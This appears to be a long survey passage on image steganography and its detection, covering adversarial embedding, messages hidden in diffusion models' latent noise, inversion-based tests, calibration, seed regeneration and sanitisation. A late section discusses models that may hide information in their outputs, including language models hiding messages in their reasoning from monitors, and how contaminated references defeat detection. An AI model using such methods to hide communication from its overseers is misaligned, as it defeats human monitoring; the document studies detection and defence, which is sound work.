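ADV-EMB and Backpack calculate new costs for each image, whereas ASDL-GAN and UT-GAN train a neural network to produce them. This network takes a cover and estimates the probability with which Alice should change each pixel. A second network acts as the steganalyzer, and the two are trained against each other. After training, the first network can process a new cover in a single pass, without the steganalyzer.

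Here too, the aim is an equilibrium in which neither network can improve by changing alone. Bernard and colleagues note that such training reaches equilibrium in theory, under certain assumptions, but that equilibrium is difficult to reach in practice. ASO, which Chaumont describes as a precursor of this approach, also had trouble converging.

UT-GAN and Backpack both use smooth approximations of the embedding changes, because whole-number changes don't provide a useful gradient, but their approximations differ. When Bernard and colleagues tried a version of UT-GAN's approximation in Backpack, XuNet's error after two rounds was 14.4%, compared with 16.8% with their own approximation. This test compares only the approximations, so it doesn't show how UT-GAN's learned costs would perform against Backpack's.

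### Adversarial embedding in AI-generated covers

All of these error rates come from photographs, so they don't show how well adversarial embedding works in AI-generated covers. The nearest evidence is a test with a different collection of photographs. Tang and colleagues used the XuNet trained on ImageNet to guide ADV-EMB in BOSSbase images, then trained new detectors on BOSSbase:

| Detector trained on BOSSbase | Error on J-UNIWARD | Error on ADV-EMB |
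|---|---|---|
| XuNet | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| GFR | 21.5% | 24.9% |
| DCTR | 28.4% | 30.1% |

For XuNet, Alice's advantage after retraining was again about 7 percentage points, so she didn't need a target detector trained on her own cover source. It is uncertain whether this would also hold if the target were trained on photographs and her covers came from an image generator, because the noise differs much more.

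A public generator would help Alice as well as the warden, because she could use its images to train a substitute detector. If the warden didn't have the right generator and settings, Alice could benefit from two mismatches at once, in the covers and in the hiding method.

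## Tests that recover the generator's starting noise

Generative steganography puts the message in the latent noise, so an ordinary steganalyzer has no embedding changes to find. Bauer and colleagues trained XuNet, YeNet and SiaStegNet on 10,000 images from their own provably secure scheme and 10,000 clean images from the same generator. All three were about 50% accurate, as expected from the security proof. But they also failed to detect the scheme by Kim and colleagues, which badly distorts the latent noise.

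In the version that Bauer and colleagues tested, Kim's scheme writes each 0 bit as the number 0 and each 1 bit as √2 or −√2, whereas clean noise also contains the values in between. The researchers ran the generator backwards on each image, counted how many of the recovered numbers fell into each of ten intervals between −3 and 3, and trained a simple classifier on the counts. With only 400 training samples, the classifier identified every stego image in the test without a false alarm.

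In theory, a picture from a deterministic generator contains the same evidence as its starting noise. The noise is easier to test because the warden knows the distribution of clean noise but not that of clean pictures.

### How inversion works

Inversion is the approximate recovery of the latent noise from a finished image. In a common kind of generator, each denoising step computes a slightly cleaner latent $x_{t-1}$ from a noisier one $x_t$:

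$$x_{t-1}=a_t x_t+b_t\,\epsilon_t(x_t)$$

Here $\epsilon_t(x_t)$ is the network's estimate of the noise in $x_t$, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are known constants. To go backwards, the warden first uses the autoencoder's encoder to turn the picture into a clean latent, then solves for the noisier latents one step at a time:

$$x_t=\frac{x_{t-1}-b_t\,\epsilon_t(x_t)}{a_t}\approx\frac{x_{t-1}-b_t\,\epsilon_t(x_{t-1})}{a_t}$$

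The exact inversion formula needs the noise estimate for $x_t$, but $x_t$ is unknown, so the usual method substitutes the estimate for $x_{t-1}$. Suppose $a_t=1$, $b_t=-0.1$ and the network's estimate is half of its input. Generation turns a latent value of 1 into 0.95. The estimate at 0.95 is 0.475, so inversion gives 0.9975 instead of 1. The next inversion step starts from this slightly wrong value, and the errors build up.

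The autoencoder adds another error. Noirault, Pevný and colleagues explain in *Better Inversion of Diffusion Models for Generative Steganography* (2026) that it is trained to preserve a picture through encoding and then decoding. Inversion instead needs a latent to survive decoding and then encoding. Saving the picture also rounds its pixel values, and JPEG compression removes more detail.

Noirault and colleagues measured the mean squared error of the recovered noise. Because the true noise has a variance of 1, guessing zero everywhere would give an error of 1. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the error was 0.22 with PNG files and 0.29 with JPEG files. Two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Z-Image Turbo, had errors of 0.38 and 0.36 with PNG files, and 0.70 and 0.73 at JPEG quality 95.

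More computation can reduce the error. The researchers searched for a latent that reproduces the received image when the generator runs forwards, instead of relying on the approximate formula. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 with PNG files, their most thorough search reduced the error from 0.22 to 0.06, but the time per image rose from 11 seconds to about nine hours. Correcting only the decoder's part of the error took 36 seconds and reduced the error to 0.11. They developed these methods to help Bob read his message, but a warden could use them too.

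The remaining errors depend on the picture's content. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) found that inversion recovers less varied noise in plain areas such as sky. For Stable Diffusion XL, the recovered noise had a standard deviation of 0.87 in plain areas and 0.96 elsewhere, compared with 1 for the true noise. The paper traced the problem mainly to the first few inversion steps. Noirault and colleagues found larger errors in smooth, bright areas, and in extreme cases the picture was still partly visible in the recovered noise.

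Even a clean image therefore gives recovered noise that isn't quite normally distributed, so a warden who tested only for normality would flag clean images as well. The warden has to compare the recovered noise with noise from clean images that came from a similar generator and went through the same inversion.

### A test based on the norm

Levecque and colleagues built such a comparison for the scheme by Hu and colleagues, using the norm of the latent noise:

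$$\lVert X\rVert=\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2+\dots+x_{16384}^2}$$

For clean noise, the norm averages about $\sqrt{16384}=128$ and varies from image to image with a variance of about ½. Hu's scheme starts with an array of +1s and −1s, whose squares always add up to 16,384. The secret mixing is a rotation, which preserves the norm, so every stego image starts from noise with a norm of exactly 128. After mixing, each number looks normally distributed when examined separately, so earlier security checks that compared only the distributions of individual numbers couldn't reveal the flaw.

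The warden sees only the recovered noise. Levecque and colleagues assume that inversion adds a random error with variance $\sigma^2$ to the norm. The recovered norm $R$ then has these distributions:

$$\text{cover: } R\sim\mathcal N\left(128,\ \tfrac12+\sigma^2\right)\qquad\text{stego: } R\sim\mathcal N\left(128,\ \sigma^2\right)$$

In the experiment, the average was 122.5 for both classes, which fits the finding that inversion pulls the recovered numbers towards zero. The variance was 5.50 for covers and 4.91 for stego images. The gap of about 0.6 is close to the predicted ½ but small compared with the variation caused by inversion.

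Since both distributions are approximately normal, the warden can use the likelihood-ratio test. Write $\mu$ for the shared average, $\sigma_0^2$ for the cover variance and $\sigma_1^2$ for the stego variance. The stego probability divided by the cover probability is

$$\Lambda(r)=\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}\exp\left[-\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2}\left(\frac1{\sigma_1^2}-\frac1{\sigma_0^2}\right)\right].$$

This exceeds 1 when

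$$(r-\mu)^2<\frac{\ln(\sigma_0^2/\sigma_1^2)}{1/\sigma_1^2-1/\sigma_0^2}\approx5.19.$$

The test therefore flags an image if its norm is within about 2.3 of the average. With these variances, it would flag 70% of stego images but also 67% of covers, which gives an error of 48.6%.

To test a batch of independent images that are either all covers or all stego images, the warden multiplies their ratios. The product exceeds 1 when the average of $(r-\mu)^2$ over the batch is below the same limit of 5.19. As the batch grows, this average approaches about 5.50 for covers and 4.91 for stego images, so the two become easier to separate.

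Levecque and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 20,000 prompts from a public collection. They generated one cover and one stego image from each prompt, estimated the average and the variances from 1,000 images of each class, and used the rest for testing. The first column of errors below follows from the two variances alone, and the others are their measurements:

| Images in the batch | Calculated error, 20 steps | Measured error, 20 steps | Measured error, 50 steps |
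|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6% | 48.4% | 46.4% |
| 10 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 40.9% |
| 100 | 34.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |

The close match suggests that the difference in variance explains nearly all of the test's success. Using 50 steps for both generation and inversion makes the recovered norm more accurate, so the missing variation is easier to see.

An error of 34% is still far too high to justify accusing anyone. If the same model held for larger batches, the warden would need about 1,700 images to reach an error of 5% at 20 steps. If only half of the images in Alice's batches carried messages, the gap in variance would be half as large and the warden would need roughly four times as many images.

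When Levecque and colleagues corrected the scheme by drawing the norm at random from its usual distribution, the error returned to about 50%.

### Nine schemes under one test

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security of Diffusion-based Generative Steganography*, tested nine schemes with a more general detector. It recovers the noise with Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 20 steps, without using the prompt. It then calculates ten statistics, including the mean, the variance and two measures of the distribution's shape, for both the noise and a transformed version of it. A classifier trained on 1,800 pairs of cover and stego images uses these statistics to label the image as cover or stego.

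For comparison, the researchers trained four image-based networks on 6,000 pairs each. In the first test, all covers and stego images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with matching settings. These are the accuracies of two of the networks and the noise detector. MN, MC and MB are three variants of Kim and colleagues' scheme.

| Scheme | SRNet | UCNet | Noise detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MB | 97.3% | 99.6% | 99.99% |
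| MC | 81.0% | 92.9% | 99.8% |
| LDStega | 98.8% | 99.95% | 99.99% |
| GSD | 49.3% | 49.7% | 99.6% |
| CRoSS | 88.4% | 93.7% | 85.7% |
| MN | 49.7% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| Gaussian Shading | 50.2% | 51.5% | 51.0% |
| StegaDDPM | 51.9% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | 51.9% | 50.7% | 51.1% |

Image-based detectors can also catch generative steganography. UCNet, a network designed for steganalysis, did well against four of the five schemes that the noise detector could catch, and it beat the noise detector on CRoSS. GSD was the only scheme that the noise detector caught easily and the image-based networks missed completely. SiaStegNet was 91.5% accurate on MC, although it had failed on that kind of scheme in Bauer and colleagues' experiment. Bauer and colleagues may have used a network trained on images from their own scheme, which would explain the difference.

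Designers distort the noise to reduce decoding errors. Inversion errors can flip the sign of a number close to zero, and about 38% of numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution lie between −0.5 and 0.5. MB avoids this range by using only +1 and −1, so Bob makes fewer mistakes, but the missing values make the scheme detectable.

Zhu and colleagues class the last four schemes in the table as distribution-preserving, meaning their noise has the same distribution as clean noise. For Hu's scheme, this conflicts with the norm test. The 51.1% accuracy doesn't resolve the conflict, because Levecque and colleagues' 48.4% error on single images is an accuracy of only 51.6%. Zhu and colleagues tested the noise detector on 200 pairs, far too few to distinguish 51.6% from guessing. A scheme can therefore look secure in tests on single images and still have a flaw that is detectable when images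 are tested in batches.

#### Mixed sources of covers

In a second test, half of the covers were photographs and half were generated images. Accuracy on the distribution-preserving schemes rose to about 74% for SiaStegNet and 63% for the noise detector, even though the hidden messages were no easier to find. A detector that labelled every photograph a cover and every generated image stego would be 75% accurate, because it would misclassify only the clean generated images. SiaStegNet had evidently learned to recognise AI-generated images, so a warden using it would accuse most people who shared one.

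Zhu and colleagues recognise this problem. Their overall score is highest when accuracy is near 100% on the distorted schemes and near 50% on the distribution-preserving ones. With mixed covers, the noise detector scored 0.86 out of 1 and the best image-based network 0.76. But because Zhu and colleagues treat Hu's scheme as undetectable, a detector that found the scheme's flaw would get a lower score.

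A third test used images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Dreamshaper 7, and varied the number of steps and the guidance, the setting that controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. Half of the covers were again photographs. The noise detector's accuracy stayed above 96% on MB, MC, LDStega and GSD, while UCNet's fell to 86% on MC.

The last test combined stego images from MN, MC, MB and GSD. The noise detector was 86.3% accurate, while the best image-based network reached 75.8%. If the four schemes were equally common, the noise detector was close to the maximum possible accuracy of about 87.5%, because even an ideal detector couldn't tell MN images from clean generated ones.

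These tests are much more realistic than tests on a single source, but the detector was trained and tested on the same mixture of sources, and the three generators are closely related. The detector's accuracy could be much lower on images from a family of models it was not trained on.

### What happens with the wrong model

Inversion requires the generator's weights, or those of a similar model. With a closed commercial generator, the warden may have neither. But Bob also has to run the generator backwards to read the message, so he and Alice will usually need a model that both can download, which the warden can download too. They could also share a private fine-tuned version, leaving the warden with only the original.

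A detector can identify some schemes using a model closely related to the one that generated the images. In the first test by Zhu and colleagues, the detector used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to recover the noise from images made with version 1.5, and it still identified four of the schemes almost perfectly. These schemes distort the noise so strongly that the distortion is detectable even after a poor inversion.

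The norm test has much less room for error, because embedding removes only about ½ from a variance of 5.5. If the wrong model added 5 to the variance of both classes, the calculated error on batches of 100 would rise from 34% to 42%. A generator with a larger latent wouldn't help, because the variance of a clean norm stays at about ½ regardless of the latent's size.

In *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied forgers who use a substitute model to recover a watermark from the latent noise. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the mismatch between models leaves a minimum error that no amount of computing can remove. A warden with the wrong model would face a similar obstacle. Because the error consists of systematic shifts and distortions rather than random noise, averaging over more images probably wouldn't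 cancel it.

The generation settings can also affect the test, although Levecque and colleagues suggest that it works equally well without the prompt or the settings. Their evidence is fairly good for the prompt, since inversion recovered about 97.5% of the message bits with or without it. But their calibration images had the same settings as their test images. If a user's settings made inversion more accurate and lowered the variance of clean norms from 5.50 to 4.91, the test would wrongly flag about 67% of that user's batches of 100 clean images.

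A shift in the average would have the opposite effect. If Alice's pictures had an average norm of 123.5 but the warden expected 122.5, the average squared deviation of her stego images would rise by 1, to 5.91, and her batch would look less suspicious than a typical clean one. Measuring the spread around the batch's own average would avoid this mistake. Cover-source mismatch can therefore affect noise tests too, and a picture's content can contribute to the mismatch because inversion errors depend on brightness and texture.

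Even knowing the right model and settings doesn't help the warden against the provably secure schemes described earlier. *Robust Provably Secure Image Steganography via Latent Iterative Optimization* (2026) presents a way for Bob to read such a scheme's messages more accurately by refining the noise he recovers. This doesn't change Alice's image, so it gives the warden no new clue.

Alice can also hide the message in the fresh random numbers that some samplers add during denoising, as Mahfuz, Channing and colleagues (2026) do in *PSyDUCK*. They find only limited security guarantees for this method, but a warden who checks only the starting noise could miss the message.

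## Using a trusted generator's outputs as the reference

A warden who has the same generator as the senders can produce as many of its images as needed and learn what its ordinary output looks like. Whether a detector calibrated on those images can flag deviations depends on how the message gets into the picture:

| Source of the message | Are the reference images clean? | Can calibration work? |
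|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the finished picture | Yes | Yes, if the settings match |
| A user puts it in the latent noise | Yes | Only if the scheme distorts the noise |
| The model itself hides it | Unknown | Not reliably |

### Setting the threshold

Calibration on a single generator would go roughly as follows:

1. Fix the weights, the sampler and its settings, the decoder, and the program that writes the file.
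2. Generate images from prompts like those that real users write, with a new seed for each.
3. Train the detector on some of these images and on copies with hidden messages.
4. Score a second group of clean images, which the detector hasn't seen, and set the threshold from these scores.
5. Measure the false-alarm rate on a third group, generated later.

The warden could skip the copies in step 3 and measure only how far an image is from the average, but that distance is a weak signal when there are many features. The clean images are more useful for setting the threshold than for training the detector.

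The decoder needs particular care because it leaves traces in every picture. Liu and colleagues sorted 21 generators by their final component and found that many share similar or identical ones. A warden who has only this component could pass photographs through it to get extra training images, but should still set the threshold on complete outputs, because their content differs from that of the photographs.

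One way to set the threshold is the conformal p-value, which compares a new image's score $s$ with the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of $n$ clean images:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

Here, # is the number of clean images that score at least as high as the new one. If the new image is clean and comes from the same source as the others, the chance that $p$ is 0.1% or less is at most 0.1%, regardless of how good the detector is.

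Suppose the warden has 999 clean images. If 4 of them score at least as high as the new image, $p$ is 5/1000, or 0.5%. If none do, $p$ is 1/1000, the lowest value possible with 999 images, so they can't support a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. A rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 clean images, and a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

The 0.1% is an average over all the sets of 999 images the warden might have generated. With one particular set, the threshold depends on a single image, and there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 0.3%. With 99,999 images, the threshold depends on the 100 highest scores, and the true rate is almost certainly between 0.07% and 0.13%. Bauer and colleagues needed about 20 seconds to generate an image with Stable Diffusion and another 20 to run the generator backwards. At that speed, calibrating a noise test on 99,999 images would take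 one graphics card about 46 days.

The guarantee is also an average over prompts. If 1% of users request line drawings and the detector flags 5% of those drawings, the overall rate can still be 0.1%, even though those users face a rate 50 times as high.

### How many alarms would be right

Suppose a million images include 100 stego images, and the detector finds 80 of them. The share of alarms that are right depends mostly on the false-alarm rate:

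| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 80 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 44% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 80 | 89% |

The table is optimistic because a stricter threshold would also miss more messages. Detecting 80% of messages at any of these false-alarm rates would be very good, since even strong networks miss many messages in photographs at a rate of 5%.

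Pooling can help if the messages come from the same person. Suppose the million images come from 10,000 senders with 100 images each, and all 100 stego images are Alice's. If the detector falsely flags 0.1% of covers, an innocent sender causes 0.1 alarms on average, while Alice causes about 80. If the warden investigates only senders with at least five alarms, Alice is almost certain to be investigated, and there is less than a 0.1% chance that any innocent sender will be. But if 100 different people each send one stego image, almost none of them will reach five alarms.

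This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. Pooling makes a persistent mismatch look like strong evidence of guilt. For example, if an innocent sender's software resizes every picture and this raises the sender's false-alarm rate to 10%, the sender has a 98% chance of causing at least five alarms.

A test that scores whole batches also needs clean batches for calibration, and 999 batches of 100 would take 99,900 images. Levecque and colleagues used a likelihood-ratio threshold for their noise test instead of conformal p-values. Errors in their estimates caused false alarms on larger batches, so they raised the threshold as the batch grew. For a batch of 100 images, the ratio had to exceed about 1.26 instead of 1.

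### Innocent causes of alarms

A calibrated detector reacts to any change that affects its score. Besides hidden messages, the likely causes include:

- **A model update.** New weights or a new decoder can change the noise in every picture.
- **A new JPEG library.** Decompressing images with a different version can be enough to raise false alarms.
- **Resizing.** This is also a strong cause of mismatch.
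- **Unusual prompts.** Pixel art or a page of dense text may have textures that are rare in the calibration images.
- **A watermark.** If the provider starts or stops marking its images, the reference is out of date.

The evidence on JPEG libraries and resizing comes from camera images, so applying it to a generator is an inference. Any of these changes could also lower the scores, and the warden would then miss messages without noticing anything unusual.

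The warden could watch for changes to the generator by running the same few thousand prompts every day and comparing the detector's scores with the original ones. A sudden rise in alarms on these images would mean that the detector needs recalibrating. This test would not reveal changes to the software that users apply to their pictures afterwards.

### The closest experiments

The best evidence for edited pictures is Pristauz-Telsnigg's thesis, in which detectors fine-tuned on a generator's own images made far fewer errors than one trained on camera images. This supports training on the generator's outputs, but the errors were measured at the threshold that worked best on each test set. It is an inference that a threshold set on clean images alone would also work well, with false alarms near 0.1%.

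Bauer and colleagues came closer to a purely clean reference when they tested for messages hidden in the latent noise. They recovered the noise from 500 clean images and compared it with the noise from stego images using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and needs no training on stego images. For Kim and colleagues' scheme, the gap was 0.055 and the p-value was about $5\times10^{-49}$. For Bauer and colleagues' own scheme, which preserves the noise distribution, the gap was 0.0006 and the p-value was 0.475, so the test detected no significant difference.

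The conditions were favourable because the researchers knew the model and its settings, and every prompt was one of 1,000 object names. They also compared whole sets of images, so the result doesn't show how often a single clean image would cause a false alarm.

A reference also helps only with the statistics the warden compares. Bauer and colleagues describe a flaw that their scheme avoids. Suppose Alice repeats each message bit six times and sets the signs of the latent numbers directly from the repeated bits. The number of positive values is then always a multiple of six, although a histogram of the values looks normal. Inversion errors would blur this count, but a warden who never thought to check it would have no chance of finding the flaw. Even an unlimited supply of clean images doesn't help the warden against a provably secure scheme.

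### When the model itself may hide information

Someone who trains or modifies a model can change its outputs in ways that users don't notice. In *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models*, Beerens and Higham (2025) fine-tuned an image generator so that its normal-looking pictures mislead image classifiers. If a model might hide information in its pictures, the warden can't assume that samples from it are clean.

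If every output carries a hidden signal, the calibration images carry it too. The detector then treats the signal as normal and flags 0.1% of the outputs, which is the false-alarm rate the warden chose.

A few contaminated images can do almost as much damage. Suppose 10 of the 999 calibration images carry messages, and the detector scores them higher than any clean image. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a new stego image raises an alarm only if it scores higher than all ten, and the chance of that is 1 in 11. The detector could have caught every message, but it now catches about 9%. It also raises no false alarms, so the warden might think it is working perfectly.

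Using a different generator as the reference wouldn't solve the problem, because its noise would differ for reasons unrelated to steganography and the warden would again face cover-source mismatch. Checking that the weights match a published file shows only that nobody has changed them since publication.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, discuss the same problem in language models that may hide information in their written reasoning. Defining a normal reference is circular there, because one would first have to know which texts hide something. They propose measuring what the text enables its readers to do:

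$$\Delta=I_{\text{rec}}-I_{\text{sen}}$$

Here $I_{\text{rec}}$ is how much the text improves the suspected receiver's performance on some task, and $I_{\text{sen}}$ is the same improvement for a trusted agent with similar abilities that doesn't know the code. Suppose both solve 40% of a set of problems without the text. With it, the receiver solves 70% and the trusted agent 45%. The gap is 30 − 5 = 25 percentage points, which suggests that the receiver is getting information that the trusted agent can't read.

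This approach can work even when the text is statistically perfect, because the evidence comes from the receiver's behaviour. But the warden has to find a task for which the hidden information is useful and a trusted agent that is truly comparable. Anwar and colleagues tested the idea on language models. Applying it to pictures is an inference, and would require access to the system or person suspected of reading them.

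### Regenerating an image from its seed

If a provider logs the prompt, seed and settings for each image, a warden with access to the log can try to recreate the cover and subtract it from the suspect file. If generation is exactly repeatable, a single changed pixel proves that someone altered the file, so the warden doesn't need a detection threshold.

The obstacle is that computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. If a machine rounded every sum to a whole number, 0.4 + 0.4 would give 1, and adding that to 100 would give 101. Adding the two 0.4s to 100 one at a time would give 100. Graphics cards (GPUs) change the order of additions depending on the hardware and the batch size, which is the number of images they generate at once. Over many denoising steps, the tiny differences this causes can grow into visible ones.

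Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, measured this for six image models. When they repeated a run on the same GPU with the same batch, every picture came out identical. When they generated a picture in a batch instead of alone, nearly every one changed, although the prompt and seed were the same. The table gives the average difference per colour value, on the scale from 0 to 255, for three diffusion models using 16-bit numbers:

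| Model | Alone or in a batch | Two types of GPU |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 8.9 | 2.3 |
| HiDream-O1 | 0 | 5.7 |

The two columns come from separate runs, so they are only roughly comparable. HiDream-O1 was the only model whose outputs did not change with batching. When it used fp8, an 8-bit number format, batching changed its outputs too, with an average difference of about 20. The two least stable models, with average differences of 30 or more, build a picture from a sequence of discrete pieces, so one changed piece affects all the later ones.

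For comparison, simple least-significant-bit embedding at 0.4 bpp changes about a fifth of the pixel values by 1, an average difference of 0.2. Changing SDXL's batch size therefore alters a picture about ten times as much as embedding the message does. The warden could still look for the scattered pattern of embedding changes in what remains after subtraction, but Conde and colleagues did not test this.

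A provider can avoid the problem by also logging the batch size, GPU type, number format and software versions, then repeating the run exactly. In the tests of diffusion models, the other prompts in the batch generally didn't affect the output as long as the batch size stayed the same. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a similar result for text models on its developers' own system. Two machines with the same type of GPU gave identical results in all 10,000 runs, while a different type of GPU gave slightly different numbers.

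An outsider who doesn't know these details has to tolerate some variation. In *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024), independent servers ran the same image model and compared hashes (short codes computed from the output) of a kind that usually stays the same when outputs differ slightly. Honest servers still agreed only 97.32% of the time, which would mean about 27,000 false alarms in a million images. A majority vote among three servers would reduce this to about 2,000. But a hash that ignores small differences may also ignore changes of one grey level.

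*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) treats the legitimate variation in a text model's outputs under a fixed seed as a distribution. A warden could do the same for images by regenerating each one with several batch sizes and GPUs. If one of the regenerated versions matches the suspect file exactly, nobody has edited the file. If none matches, the warden can check whether the file differs from the regenerated versions more than they differ from one another, but a file with a small message could easily pass this check.

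More simply, the provider could store a cryptographic hash of each picture at generation. At 32 bytes each, a million hashes take up 32 megabytes. Any later edit would change the hash, but that includes innocent edits such as resizing.

#### Checking the seed itself

Seeds can also help detect messages hidden in the latent noise. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) presents SeedSnitch, a method for finding the seed behind someone else's picture. It converts the picture to a latent with the generator's encoder and measures how close the latent is to each candidate seed's starting noise. A provider could use the same comparison to check whether a picture matches its logged seed, without generating the picture again. If Alice had replaced the noise with an encrypted message, the picture probably wouldn't match. The comparison is much too coarse to reveal edited pixels.

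If the service chooses the seeds, users cannot write messages into the noise, but Alice could still hide a few bits by selecting among finished pictures.

None of these checks would detect a model that itself hides information in its images, because regenerating an image with the same weights would also reproduce the hidden signal.

### Removing messages without detecting them

A warden who controls the channel can try to destroy any message by slightly altering every image, which is called sanitisation. This needs no threshold and accuses nobody, but it also changes innocent people's pictures.

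Frants and Agaian (2025), in *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways*, tested it on 64 small images made with Pulsar, a scheme that hides messages in the random numbers used during denoising. Their own method, ADS, adds a little noise to the picture, pushes the result in the direction that most disturbs a denoising network, and then removes the noise in one step. The pixel changes in the table are root-mean-square differences on the scale from 0 to 255, calculated from the reported image quality:

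| Treatment | Messages that failed to decode | Typical pixel change | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0 | 0.3 ms |
| JPEG at quality 90 | 89% | 1.7 | 1.8 ms |
| JPEG at quality 70 | 100% | 3.4 | 1.7 ms |
| Shrinking to 224 pixels and back to 256 | 59% | 3.9 | 2.0 ms |
| Strong blur | 100% | 7.7 | 2.1 ms |
| ADS, colour-aware version | 98% | 1.2 | 83 ms |

ADS changed the pictures less than any other treatment in the table, but took about 50 times as long as JPEG compression. For a million images, that is 23 hours on one graphics card instead of half an hour.

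With only 64 images, even a failure rate of 100% means that up to about 5% of messages could survive in the long run. Frants and Agaian also used an unusual measure of failure, counting a message as decoded if at most 48% of its bits were wrong, although random guessing gets 50% wrong. Many of the messages they counted as decoded may therefore have been unreadable, so the milder treatments may be more effective than they look.

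Other schemes are harder to disrupt with compression. Bauer and colleagues could read 40% of their messages after JPEG compression at quality 75, and 50% after shrinking the pictures from 512 to 256 pixels. Cropping them to 509 by 509 pixels left only 3% readable. Even then, 98% of the bits were correct, so a sender who repeated each bit more times could probably still get a short message through.
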